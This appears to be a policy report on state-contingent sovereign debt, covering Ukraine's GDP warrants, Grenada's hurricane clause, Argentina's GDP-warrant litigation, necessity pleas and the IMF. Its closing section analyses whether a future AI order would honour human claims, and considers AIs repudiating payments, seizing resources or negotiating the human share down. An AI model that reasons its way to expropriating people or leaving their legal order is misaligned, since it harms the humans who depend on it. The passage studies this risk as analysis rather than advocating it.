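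Ukraine also accepted a clause that penalises it if it defaults or seeks another restructuring. *Reset with Side Effects* (2026), published by the German debt-relief campaign erlassjahr.de, explains that holders could then reclaim the original value of the warrants, minus what they have received, with compound interest at 7.75 per cent from November 2015. At that rate, an unpaid $100 would have grown to about $211 by November 2025. The paper argues that the clause could obstruct relief that Ukraine is likely to need, since official creditors have promised to restructure their own claims by spring 2027. The clause applies whatever the reason for the default, including the war.

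The contract failed because it based payments on one year's growth without requiring output to have regained its earlier peak. It did require GDP to exceed a threshold, but measured it in current dollars, so inflation could raise the figure when the exchange rate was stable. Between 2015 and 2019, Ukraine's dollar GDP rose by 69 per cent, from $91 billion to $154 billion, while its real output rose by about 12 per cent. In 2023 dollar GDP was $181 billion, well above the threshold, even though the economy had lost a quarter of its output. Payments after 2025 had no cap, so a badly timed one could be enormous.

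A better test would have allowed payments only once real GDP exceeded its previous peak. Ukraine would then have owed nothing for 2023. At the end of 2025 its economy still had to grow by about 27 per cent to regain its 2021 level. The drafters had given much less thought to a debtor's bad luck than to its dishonesty. Weil notes that they protected holders unusually well against a government that manipulated its GDP figures, even letting holders demand repurchase at face value in some circumstances.

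### Grenada's hurricane clause

In 2004 Hurricane Ivan destroyed or badly damaged almost 90 per cent of the houses in the Caribbean state of Grenada and caused damage worth more than twice its annual GDP. Grenada restructured its debt in 2005 and again in 2015, when it became the first state to put a hurricane clause in its bonds.

Ho and Fontana describe how the clause works. Grenada buys storm insurance from the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), a regional pool that pays according to a model of the damage. If a cyclone causes between $15 million and $30 million of modelled losses, Grenada may defer its next half-yearly payment of interest and principal. If losses reach $30 million, it may defer the next two. It must send the bonds' trustee a CCRIF report confirming the loss. The deferred interest is added to the principal, and later instalments rise to cover the postponed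 payments. Grenada can use the clause at most three times.

The parties negotiated at length over the trigger and considered both wind speed and economic losses, according to Climate Home News' *In a world first, Grenada activates debt pause after Hurricane Beryl destruction*. They chose an insurance payout from CCRIF, which left an existing institution to decide whether a disaster had occurred. CCRIF loses money when it confirms a disaster, so it has no reason to invent one for Grenada's benefit.

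Hurricane Beryl struck Grenada on 1 July 2024, and CCRIF (2024) announced about $44 million of payouts to the country on 9 July. In August the government notified its bondholders that the modelled loss exceeded $30 million and that it would defer the payments due in November and the following May, the first time any state had used such a clause. Jones (2024) reported for Reuters that these payments came to just over $12.5 million on a $112 million bond, and that Grenada was also deferring about $5 million on other loans.

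The prime minister put the damage at about a third of annual output, while the IMF (2025) put it at more than 16 per cent of GDP. In an ordinary negotiation, the parties could have spent months arguing over that gap. The gap did not matter under the clause, which counted only the insurer's figure.

Grenada could probably have afforded the deferred payments, which came to little more than 1 per cent of GDP. The government ran an overall budget surplus of 6.6 per cent of GDP in 2024, helped by a surge of revenue from selling citizenship to investors, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Debt Report 2025*. But its creditors had agreed in 2015 to wait after a severe storm, whatever the state of the treasury, so no one had to decide whether Grenada could pay. Creditors who excused only inability to pay would have had grounds to refuse. The debt report records that Grenada made all its other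 payments on time in 2025 and will honour the deferred ones on the revised terms.

This was a mild test of the clause. The relief covered less than a tenth of the damage, even by the IMF's estimate, and the government's finances were healthy before the storm. After a disaster on the scale of Ivan, a year's delay would not have restored Grenada's ability to pay, and the clause does not forgive any debt. These modest terms help explain why creditors accepted it. S&P Global's *Our Approach To Rating Sovereign Debt Instruments That Include Climate-Resilient Deferral Clauses* (2024) indicates that the agency generally does not treat such a deferral as a default if the contract defines the disaster in advance, an independent authority confirms it, and interest on the postponed payments keeps their present value unchanged.

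Barbados adopted a broader version in its restructuring of 2018 and 2019. It added earthquakes and extreme rainfall, lowered the loss threshold to as little as $5 million, and put the clause into nearly all its debt, so that a deferral could free up almost 15 per cent of GDP. With more money at stake, bondholders worried about abuse, so the later bonds let holders of half the principal block a deferral within 15 days. Creditors can therefore refuse relief after a genuine disaster, which brings back some of the dispute that a trigger is supposed to end. Artemis quotes the rating agency Fitch as saying it would treat a deferral against the wishes of a majority as a default.

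### The bonds of Sri Lanka and Zambia

Two later restructurings used triggers that seem designed to avoid a repeat of Ukraine's experience. In December 2024 Sri Lanka exchanged about $12.5 billion of defaulted bonds, mostly for "macro-linked" ones. Payments on these will step up or down once, from 2028, depending on the country's average dollar GDP over 2025, 2026 and 2027. Averaging over three years dampens the effect of a single rebound. Payments can rise only if real growth also passes a separate test, so a strong currency alone cannot raise them. As of October 2026 the trigger has changed no payments, because the measuring period runs through 2027. Since there is only one adjustment, a slump in 2030 would not reduce payments.

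Zambia exchanged its bonds for two new ones in June 2024. One pays very little interest and matures in the 2050s, unless the country does better than its creditors assumed. In that case, interest rises sharply and the bond matures in the 2030s. This happens if the IMF and the World Bank raise their assessment of how much debt Zambia can carry, or if its exports and government revenue beat IMF projections. The test period runs from 2026 to 2028. Like Ukraine's warrants, the trigger can only increase what the state pays. But it can do so only once, and the contract states the new terms in advance, so Zambia at least knows the most it could owe.

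### Why few states issue such bonds in ordinary times

All these instruments came out of restructurings. Creditors who are about to lose money have reason to accept an unusual term as compensation, and the government doesn't have to find a willing buyer. GDP-linked bonds sold in ordinary times have to compete with the government's plain bonds, and investors will ask for a higher return on them.

Part of that return pays them for bearing the country's growth risk. In the standard model of asset prices, this premium depends on how closely the country's growth follows the investor's other assets. If the bond's return falls 2 per cent when world share prices fall 10 per cent, and shares earn 5 percentage points more than safe assets, the bond should earn 1 point more than safe assets (0.2 × 5). Borensztein and Mauro used this method to estimate a premium of about 1 point for Argentina, and Kamstra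 and Shiller suggested about 1.5 points for the United States.

Even a 1-point premium is expensive on a large debt. In the last row of the table, it adds about 1 per cent of GDP to the debt every year, good or bad. Over ten years, it adds roughly as much as the single bad year adds to the plain debt. A government should accept this cost only if a sudden rise in its debt could push it into a crisis. Countries with steady output and easy credit therefore have little reason to buy the insurance, and those that need it most may have to pay the highest premium.

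Investors have demanded much more than these calculations imply, because they also want compensation for novelty and for the difficulty of selling. Each warrant so far has had its own formula, so investors have to build a new model for each. The resulting valuations can be sensitive to small changes in the growth forecast. Paraschiy valued Ukraine's warrants at about half their face value when he assumed that the country's dollar GDP would grow by 6.7 per cent a year, and at about 130 per cent of face value when he assumed 7.3 per cent. Few investors want to hold much of a security whose price could more than double or halve because a twenty-year growth forecast was wrong by 0.6 percentage points.

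Distrust lowers the price further. After forecasters had raised their estimates of Ukraine's growth, its warrants traded at around 85, while JP Morgan valued them at about 135, according to GlobalCapital's *Ukraine's GDP warrants price in a lack of trust*. The 37 per cent discount suggests that investors doubted Ukraine would pay a large sum if it came to owe one. Events in 2025 partly confirmed their doubts, though the reason was a war that neither side had factored into the price.

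Investors also have to trust the statistics, which Argentina's warrants gave them reason to doubt. Even honest revisions can change the payment. Ukraine's finance ministry documents put the country's growth in 2023 at 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 per cent. Without a cap, the difference between the lowest and highest figures would have changed the payment by about 0.12 per cent of GDP, or some $200 million.

A government that owes less when its economy does badly may also try less hard to make it do well. This is Atkeson's underinvestment problem, created here by the contract's terms. Under the formula in Ukraine's GDP warrants, each extra point of growth above 4 per cent cost the state 0.4 per cent of GDP. Supporters of GDP-linked bonds reply that voters punish slow growth far more severely than any bond could reward it. The extra growth also raises tax revenue every year afterwards, while the state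 paid warrant holders for it only once. A government is therefore unlikely to sabotage growth. It might still postpone a painful reform if creditors would receive much of the early gain, and a minister near the end of a term would care little about the later revenue.

Short terms of office also discourage governments from issuing the bonds, because the government that issues them pays the premium from the first year, while the relief may go to a successor from another party. The announcement alone may also raise the premium, because investors may suspect that a finance ministry that wants insurance against a slump has figures they haven't seen.

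## Who measures the hardship and who judges the plea

Even when a contract specifies what triggers a change in payments, a debtor that wants to pay less can dispute whether the conditions were met, and it has an advantage if its own statisticians do the measuring. Grenada's bonds leave the measurement to an insurer, whereas Argentina's GDP warrants left it to Argentina. In 2026, claims about Argentina's growth in 2013 and later years were still pending in London and New York courts.

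### How Argentina's growth missed the threshold

Argentina issued the warrants with its restructured bonds in 2005 and 2010. According to the High Court's judgment in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), they grew out of a disagreement about long-run growth. The economy ministry expected 3 per cent a year, while some creditors thought 4.5 or 5 per cent possible and wanted larger payments. The warrants promised those creditors extra money if they turned out to be right.

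The Court of Appeal, in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), sets out three conditions for a payment in any year from 2005 to 2034:

- Real GDP had to be above the figure for that year in a table in the contract.
- Real GDP had to grow faster than the figures in the table, which rose by 4.26 per cent in 2005, 3.22 per cent in 2013 and 3 per cent from 2015.
- Total payments could not exceed 48 per cent of the warrants' face amount.

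Early drafts had only the first growth test, which compared the level of output with the table. The negotiators added the second, on annual growth, because output could stay above the table in a year of weak growth. In a year that passed both tests, holders shared 5 per cent of the excess over the table. By 2013 several years of fast growth had lifted output well above the table, so a large payment depended on whether that year's growth was just above or just below 3.22 per cent.

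Argentina paid about $10 billion on the warrants in their early years. It paid nothing for 2009 and 2012, and everyone agreed that growth in those years had been too slow to require a payment.

The trouble began with a change of base year. To strip out inflation, statisticians value each year's output at the prices of one fixed year. They also decide which goods to count and how much weight to give each. As an economy changes, the old prices and weights describe it less well, so statisticians "rebase" to a newer year from time to time. 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023) explains that INDEC, a statistics institute under Argentina's economy ministry, moved from 1993 prices to 2004 prices in March 2014 and stopped publishing the old series. On the new series, the economy had grown by 2.92 per cent in 2013, which was 0.3 percentage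 points too little for a payment, so Argentina paid nothing.

Argentina had good reasons to rebase its GDP series. International guidance recommends doing so every five to ten years, and the 1993 prices were two decades old. The Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case* reports that the IMF had asked for the change. In 2013 Argentina had become the first country the IMF censured for misreporting statistics. Private economists had doubted the official figures since 2007, when the government replaced senior staff at INDEC. Bloomberg (2014) reported that the new series brought growth into line with private estimates.

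The holders noticed that the change had saved the government a great deal of money, and that the government had withdrawn the series they would have used to check it. Four funds alleged in London that Argentina had rebased to avoid paying (*Argentina loses US$1.5-billion UK appeal over GDP linked bonds*, Buenos Aires Times). In New York the hedge fund Aurelius made a similar accusation, and a judge ordered Argentina to reveal how it had measured its 2013 output (*Argentine warrants more than double after ruling favours Aurelius*, Buenos Aires Times). President Javier Milei's cabinet chief later sided with the holders on this point, blaming the case on "manipulation of data" under Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, though he had a political interest in blaming her (*Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina*, Buenos Aires Times).

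Both accounts could be true. The old series put growth in 2008 at 6.76 per cent and the new one at 3.10 per cent, which is below the threshold for that year. If the new series is nearer the truth, Argentina paid its holders for growth in 2008 that had largely not happened, and corrected its figures in a year when the correction saved it money. When to rebase is one of the choices a government makes in producing GDP figures. The Court of Appeal observed that "true" GDP does not exist, since every published figure depends on choices that a government may legitimately make.

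### The adjustment clause

The drafters had foreseen rebasing. They wrote the table in 1993 pesos, and the contract requires the parties to multiply the table's figure by GDP in the new prices divided by GDP in 1993 prices, each "for such Reference Year". Without this conversion, output would have easily exceeded the table's figure every year, because the wider coverage of the 2004 series alone raised measured GDP by about 27 per cent.

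Argentina wanted to convert the whole table with a single fraction, taken from 2012, the last year it had measured in the old prices. The holders wanted a separate fraction for each year. All the figures in the example below are invented except the growth rates of 2.92 and 3.22 per cent.

| | 2012 | 2013 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, old series | 100 | 105 | 5% |
| GDP, new series | 180 | 185.3 | 2.92% |
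| Contract's table, in old prices | 80 | 82.6 | 3.22% |
| Table converted with the 2012 fraction (Argentina) | 144 | 148.6 | 3.22% |
| Table converted year by year (holders) | 144 | 145.7 | 1.2% |

On Argentina's reading, growth of 2.92 per cent falls short of 3.22 per cent. On the holders' reading, it easily passes a threshold of 1.2 per cent. The year-by-year fraction lowers the threshold because the new series shows slower growth than the old one. If N is GDP in the new series, O is GDP in the old series and T is the figure in the table, the holders' growth test is:

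N₂₀₁₃/N₂₀₁₂ > (T₂₀₁₃ × N₂₀₁₃/O₂₀₁₃) / (T₂₀₁₂ × N₂₀₁₂/O₂₀₁₂)

The new series cancels out, which leaves:

O₂₀₁₃/O₂₀₁₂ > T₂₀₁₃/T₂₀₁₂

The same happens in the test of the level of output. Under the holders' reading, the old series determines every payment until the warrants expire in 2035, although INDEC no longer publishes it. Argentina's lawyers objected that this would tie payments to an "obsolete 1993 measure of GDP". They had a point, since the experts on both sides agreed that rebasing is meant to make the figures more accurate. But the negotiators chose the thresholds with the 1993 series in mind, so those thresholds are a poor test of growth measured by a different series.

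Lawyers for Argentina and for several large investors had studied the wording before the first warrants went on sale. Settling what it meant still took a 17-day trial and an appeal, and more than half of the roughly 800 pages of written argument at the trial dealt with this one clause. Alejo Costa, a strategist at the investment bank BTG Pactual, complained in the Buenos Aires Times that the warrants were "very poorly drafted" and left it unclear how to calculate GDP.

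### Two courts and the right to sue

In April 2023 the High Court accepted the holders' reading and ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion to all holders of the euro warrants. The holders won on the wording alone, so they did not have to prove what officials had intended. The judge declined to decide whether Argentina had acted in bad faith because he thought it undesirable to rule unnecessarily on so serious an allegation against a sovereign state. The court did not find that Argentina had manipulated its statistics, although some press reports, such as Crónica's *Cupón PBI*, say it condemned Argentina for doing so.

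According to the *Application Notice* (2026) in a later claim, the court also ordered Argentina in June 2023 to publish GDP figures for 2014 onwards in 1993 prices. Few creditors of a state have ever obtained such an order. The Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in June 2024, and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

The holders won but have not collected much money. They received a €313 million guarantee that Argentina had posted to appeal. In February 2026 the court ordered the government to disclose foreign bank accounts and contracts with oil companies (Infobae's *La Justicia británica ordenó a la Argentina revelar activos* (2026)). In April it ordered Lloyds Bank to freeze any Argentine state assets it held until a hearing later that month (Infobae's *Caso cupón PBI* (2026)). Argentina is also resisting enforcement in the United States by claiming sovereign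 immunity.

The dispute over measurement has also started again. In March, the holders' law firm, Quinn Emanuel, issued a statement on the unpaid judgment. *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026) puts the judgment at about €1.6 billion with interest and announces a new claim for roughly the same amount for 2017, 2021 and 2022. Argentina has now published figures in 1993 prices, but the holders say it did not use a method as close as possible to its old one, as the court had ordered. The new series puts output in 2013 at 12.5 per cent below the level the court had found. The court's remedy left Argentina in charge of the figure, and a lower starting level makes it harder for output in any later year to exceed the level set in the table. According to Crónica, the London timetable runs to November 2027.

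The dollar warrants carry the same payment terms under New York law, but their holders have fared far worse. The Second Circuit's *Argentine GDP-Linked Securities Litigation* (2025) explains why. The contract's "no-action clause" bars individual holders from suing unless the trustee, the bank that represents all holders, has declined their request to sue. An exception lets any holder sue alone for unpaid principal or interest. Aurelius and the other funds had not followed the notice procedure, so they argued that the exception covered them.

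The court disagreed. It reasoned that the money was neither principal nor interest, because a warrant guaranteed no payment and any payment depended on how the economy performed. Because their claims were state-contingent, the warrant holders lost the right to sue alone that ordinary bondholders would have had. The court dismissed the suit in July 2025 without considering whether Argentina owed the money.

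In September 2025 a New York judge applied the same clause to nine funds suing over later years. Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Obtains Dismissal of Claims for Argentina in Litigation Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2025), an account by Argentina's lawyers, says she let the trustee's contract claims continue, except those for 2014 to 2016, which it had brought too late. She also dismissed its bad-faith claim. Aurelius and other funds filed a new suit in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026) reports that holders of at least 25 per cent had by then made the written request to the trustee. By mid-2026, according to Crónica, the judge had not decided whether that suit could go ahead.

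In London the funds, which held about 48 per cent of the euro warrants, had complained to the trustee before suing, and the High Court held that they could have judgment in their own names. That judgment is now final. The other group of holders, who had been promised payment on the same terms for the same year, has spent years arguing about who may sue. No-action clauses legitimately stop one holder from upsetting an arrangement that suits the rest. But where thousands of people each hold a small claim, requiring a quarter of them to act together before any can sue may protect the debtor better than any loophole in the trigger. A short time limit makes this worse, because it may run out while the holders are still looking for one another.

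### What outside measures can detect

Courts can decide which data series applies, but they rarely know whether the government reported the figures honestly. Economists have tried to find out by comparing official statistics with evidence that governments do not control.

Alberto Cavallo's *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) estimated inflation from prices on supermarket websites. Its estimates were close to the official rates in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but nearly three times the official rate in Argentina. Understating inflation reduced what Argentina owed on its inflation-linked bonds. It can also make real growth look too high, which would have increased what Argentina owed on the GDP warrants.

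Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with satellite records of light at night, which no finance ministry compiles. Brighter lights generally accompany higher output. If all governments reported honestly, a given increase in light should go with about the same increase in reported GDP everywhere, after allowing for differences in economic structure. Martínez found that reported GDP rises more in autocracies for the same increase in light. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 3 per cent would be reported as about 4 per cent.

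A debtor pleading hardship wants to look poorer. Martínez's most relevant result is therefore that he found no sign of the exaggeration among countries whose average income was still below the cut-off for cheap loans from the World Bank's International Development Association. Andrew Kerner, Morten Jerven and Alison Beatty (2017) looked for understated income in *Does It Pay to Be Poor?* and found some evidence that the reported incomes of aid-dependent countries cluster just below the cut-off. A contract that pays less when output is low would give every issuer a similar reason to report low figures.

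Night lights would not have settled the Argentine case, however. Vernon Henderson, Adam Storeygard and David Weil found in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012) that a 10 per cent increase in light goes with growth of roughly 3 per cent. A growth shortfall of 0.3 percentage points therefore corresponds to a change of about 1 per cent in a country's light, much less than the usual error in a single year's reading. For countries with poor statistics, they recommend giving lights and official figures about equal weight. Light data can expose a large falsehood, or a small one repeated over many years and countries, but a court could not use them to determine which side of a threshold growth fell on in a single year.

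Lights also miss some kinds of hardship and exaggerate others. A failed harvest barely dims a country, while a damaged power grid may black out cities whose factories keep running on generators. If payments depended on lights, a government could also switch off street lamps to appear poorer. A drafter can limit these problems by combining measures with different weaknesses, such as lights, electricity use and exports recorded by trading partners.

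None of these measures would detect a government rebasing its statistics in a convenient year, which is what Argentina's creditors complained of most, because the published figures may all be defensible. To guard against this, a contract has to say which series counts, who maintains it if the government abandons it, and how to convert the thresholds to a new base year.

### Pleading necessity before a tribunal

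If a contract has no trigger, or has one that the disaster does not set off, someone must judge the debtor's hardship afterward. International law allows a state to plead necessity, under conditions that the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in 2001. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned. A state that has contributed to the situation cannot use the plea. The obligation revives when the emergency ends.

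Argentina raised this plea in arbitration after its 2001 crisis. It had promised foreign owners of its gas companies that they could charge customers in dollars, then converted the charges to devalued pesos and froze them. Owners and other investors sought compensation under a treaty between Argentina and the United States. Panels of three arbitrators heard their cases at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. The investor chooses one arbitrator, the state chooses another, and the two sides try to agree on a third, who presides. If they cannot agree, the president of the World Bank chooses, as chairman of ICSID's governing council.

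Three panels considered the same crisis under the same treaty.

| Case | How severe was the crisis? | Had Argentina helped cause it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Serious, but short of total collapse | Yes, enough to bar the plea | Argentina owed $133 million |
| LG&E (2006) | Severe enough from December 2001 to April 2003 | The investors had not proved it | Nothing owed for those 17 months; $57 million for other periods |
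| Continental Casualty (2008) | Severe enough, even without total collapse | Not enough to bar the plea | Argentina owed $2.8 million, on one part of the claim |

The crisis was the same in the first two cases, so the evidence cannot explain why the results differed. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both panels. Much depended on how strictly each panel read the words "only way". A government in a crisis nearly always has some alternative, and economists nearly always disagree about whether it would have worked. The CMS panel therefore concluded that Argentina had not shown that its measures were the only way, while the LG&E panel accepted that the country needed a sweeping emergency package. The Continental panel relied mainly on a separate treaty clause that allowed measures necessary for public order or essential security. It asked whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative,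 which is an easier test for a debtor to pass.

The panels also disagreed about self-inflicted hardship. Few debt crises are pure bad luck, so a strict rule against any state that contributed to its own crisis would bar almost every debtor. The CMS panel asked whether Argentina's contribution was substantial and decided that it was. The Continental panel took into account that the IMF and others had supported the policies that later failed. The LG&E panel required the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed, and they failed to do so. In a close case, the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

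Later reviews did not make the law clearer. ICSID lets the losing side ask a new committee of three to annul an award, but only for a few serious defects. In 2007 a committee found that the CMS panel had made grave errors of law, notably by equating the treaty's clause with the general plea of necessity. It let the order to pay stand because errors of law are not a ground for annulment. In 2010 another committee annulled a $106 million award to the energy company Enron. The panel had relied on evidence from Sebastian Edwards, whose study of haircuts is discussed earlier in this report, and the committee objected that the panel had substituted an economist's opinion for the legal test.

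The plea threatens bondholders less than these cases suggest. In a 2007 case about Argentina's bonds, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found no general rule of international law that lets a state refuse to pay private creditors on grounds of necessity, though one judge dissented. Even the Continental panel, which sympathised with Argentina, awarded the company money for its treasury bills. Argentina had offered to replace them with much less valuable securities in late 2004, when the economy was already recovering and the emergency no longer justified such terms.

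Necessity is slower and less predictable than a trigger. The CMS panel ruled more than three years after the measures it judged. The plea also treats fault as all or nothing. A state that is 30 per cent to blame for a crisis may get full relief from one panel and none from another, whereas Orvania's lenders would want to excuse only the part caused by the drought.

### The IMF as judge of hardship

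Most sovereign debtors in trouble go to the IMF and never argue necessity before a tribunal. The IMF normally may not lend to a country with unsustainable debt unless the country is taking steps to restructure it. To decide whether a debt is sustainable, IMF staff prepare a "debt sustainability analysis" that projects growth, interest rates and budgets over several years. They ask whether the government could stabilise its debt with a budget surplus that is economically and politically feasible and still leaves room for reasonable growth. If not, the analysis indicates roughly how much relief the country needs.

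In its simplest form, the calculation uses the debt formula from the previous section. The largest debt that a given primary surplus can hold steady is:

debt = surplus × (1 + growth) / (interest rate − growth)

Suppose a country owes 120 per cent of GDP at 5 per cent interest and can run a surplus of at most 2.5 per cent of GDP. If its economy grows by 2 per cent a year, it can sustain a debt of 85 per cent of GDP and needs to shed nearly a third of what it owes. If growth is 3 per cent, it can sustain about 129 per cent and needs no relief. Nobody can reliably forecast a country's growth over a decade to within one percentage point, and estimating the largest feasible surplus partly means judging how much austerity voters will tolerate. Real analyses include many more variables and test against shocks, but their results are still sensitive to these two estimates.

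This standard is much easier for a debtor to meet than necessity. The IMF does not ask whether the debtor had alternatives, and a government that caused its own crisis can still qualify, though it must change its policies as a condition of the loan. That makes sense for an institution meant to help its members recover, but creditors' losses are no smaller when the government was reckless.

The IMF does look at how the debtor behaves towards its creditors. Under a policy that dates from 1989, it can lend to a government that has stopped paying private creditors if the government is making a good-faith effort to reach an agreement with them. In 2002 the IMF's Executive Board clarified that the debtor should start talking early, share relevant information and give creditors a chance to comment on the restructuring plan, though it does not have to accept what they say.

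A government can easily satisfy such a test on paper. The High Court records that Argentina held more than 80 meetings with bondholders before its 2005 offer. Many bondholders complained that the government presented its terms at these meetings without negotiating them, and the IMF kept supporting Argentina for much of that time.

Nobody appoints the IMF to arbitrate impartially between a particular debtor and its creditors. Its managing director appoints the staff, and the Executive Board approves the loans. Member countries' votes on the Board depend largely on the size of their economies, so the governments of rich creditor countries have great influence. Private creditors have no vote. The IMF is also a creditor, and by custom debtors repay it first. A larger haircut for bondholders makes the IMF's loans safer, but if it finds the debt unsustainable, it may have to admit that it has already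 lent too much.

The IMF's 2010 loan to Greece shows how much these pressures can matter. The rules then allowed a loan that large only if staff judged the country's debt sustainable with high probability, which they could not do for Greece. The Board created an exception for crises that might spread to other countries, and the loan went ahead without a restructuring. In a 2013 evaluation, the IMF conceded that an early restructuring would have been better for Greece, but noted that the other euro countries had opposed one. The Board abolished the exception in 2016.

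Creditors have disputed findings of hardship too. In March 2020 IMF staff judged Argentina's debt unsustainable and estimated that the country needed $55 billion to $85 billion of relief on its foreign-currency payments over a decade. Bondholders rejected the government's opening offer and obtained considerably better terms that August. Sri Lanka's bondholders thought the IMF's growth forecasts were too low, and the macro-linked bonds described earlier allowed them to settle without agreeing on a forecast.

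The IMF's view of good faith now also bears on the GDP warrants. In August 2025 an IMF report on Argentina mentioned talks between the government and the warrant holders who won the London judgment. The holders replied that no negotiations were under way and asked the IMF to correct the report, according to Infobae. The IMF had treated a settlement with two other funds, Bainbridge and Attestor, as a step to complete before talks on the judgment resumed, and that settlement was approved in June 2026, as Maza (2026) reports in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*. The warrant holders have a final judgment from a court that both sides accepted in the contract, but they still depend partly on whether the IMF thinks Argentina is trying hard enough to settle with them.

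## Whether an AI order would have reason to pay, and what hardship would mean for it

Argentina has resisted its warrant holders' claims for years, but its creditors have some hope of payment because it still wants things that others control, such as IMF loans and foreign investment. An AI order might want nothing that people control. Whether people could rely on a claim against it depends on the conditions that made Orvania pay: what the debtor would lose by repudiating, how much it values the future, who else would react, and whether it still needs anything from its creditors.

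Writers who ask whether advanced AI systems would respect human property mostly discuss violence and seizure and say little about default. Applying the repayment conditions to an AI order is therefore an inference from the sovereign debt model.

### A debtor with nothing left to borrow

Orvania repays because it will want to borrow again, but a human claim on an AI order would bring the order no new money. People would already have handed over whatever they exchanged for the claim, such as land, savings or their consent to AI systems running the economy, and from then on only the order would make payments.

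By repudiating, the order would save this year's payment and every later one. Let p be the yearly payment, v the yearly benefit that the order would lose from next year if it stopped paying, and δ its discount rate. It has a selfish reason to pay only if:

v/δ ≥ p + p/δ, which simplifies to v ≥ (1 + δ)p

A payment of 100 a year has to protect benefits of at least 105 a year at a discount rate of 5 per cent, or 101 at 1 per cent. Patience hardly matters here, though it greatly raised the ceiling on Orvania's debt. A more patient order gives more weight to the endless payments as well as to the endless benefits. If people have nothing more to offer and nobody else reacts to a default, v is zero and the order has no reason to pay anything.

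An order that cared about people might pay anyway. Guive Assadi, of the AI company Mechanize, expects the first advanced AIs to be fairly easy to align with human wishes. But he told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that values would drift as later AIs replaced them. A claim meant to last for generations therefore needs some support besides goodwill. That support could come from trade with people, the cost of leaving the existing legal system, or other AIs.

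### Whether trade with people would make it pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They begin with a game between humans and AIs in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

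Enforceable contracts add another choice, a small trade worth 3 to each side, which they can repeat as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized. To keep the peace, each side only has to see that continued trade is worth more than a single seizure, so neither has to trust a peace treaty that no court could enforce after a war.

The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the AI is patient. At a discount rate of ρ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3(1 + ρ)/ρ today, which exceeds 5,000 only if ρ is below about 0.06 per cent. That limit is equivalent to a yearly rate of about 24 per cent if there is one trade a day, but only about 0.06 per cent if there is one trade a year. Salib and Goldstein say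 the payoffs are only schematic, but patience clearly matters when a debtor can seize a large sum at once.

An AI order might be an impatient debtor, even though it need not grow old. If it could earn 30 per cent a year by building more computers, a dollar next year would be worth only 77 cents to it today. It would then have reason to seize the 5,000 even if it could trade every day, unless the gains from trade were also growing quickly. The AIs in charge might also be impatient because they expect newer models to replace them within a year or two, as a finance minister expects to leave office.

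The trading must also have no known end, because otherwise each side would plan to attack just before the other did. Each side must also expect the other to keep trading, since mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

For the trade to last, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs outperform them at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour will still pay an accountant $300 to do them, because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. But the argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy to live and the AI could do the same work with less.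 It would then have reason to take the power supply for itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal gives people no protection once they have nothing to offer.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Such evidence comes from people who remained useful to one another, so it can't show what would happen if one side became useless to the other.

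Even if human work keeps its value, the argument protects people only as trading partners. Someone who lives on a dividend sells the order nothing. The order could pay its human technicians promptly and cancel everyone's dividends, unless the technicians refused to work for a debtor that had cheated their parents. They would have to react like Cole and Kehoe's workers, who may stop trusting a government that cheats its bankers.

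Peace also doesn't settle how much people receive. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, they can expect 76 per cent from war and people can expect 4 per cent. The AIs will then accept peace only if people receive no more than 24 per cent. People with a claim to 30 per cent would do better to accept a cut than to fight for the full amount. As AIs grew stronger, they could therefore negotiate the human share down, and they could open those negotiations by claiming hardship.

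### Paying because leaving would cost more

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that humans should give AIs a stake in existing law while they still own nearly everything AIs need. He expects thousands of firms to come to employ both humans and AIs. An AI that left the legal system would have to build its own factories and power stations, while its rivals leased them from people and grew faster. In the repayment condition, v is what an AI firm would lose by leaving the legal system.

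Patel compares human claimants to pensioners. By his estimate, Americans with six-figure incomes give up roughly a fifth of their pay to support old people they have never met. They pay because becoming outlaws or emigrating would be worse, and he thinks AIs might support people for the same reason. He adds that a 99 per cent tax might drive the taxpayers away. Even a well-drafted claim is therefore unsafe if AIs would be better off leaving than honouring it.

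This support is strongest at the start, when people own the computers and the capital, and weakens as AI firms build their own. A reader replying to Patel objects that groups that lose economic power, as Europe's aristocracy did, rarely keep political power. Governments serve working people partly because they depend on them, and might need them much less once AIs did the work.

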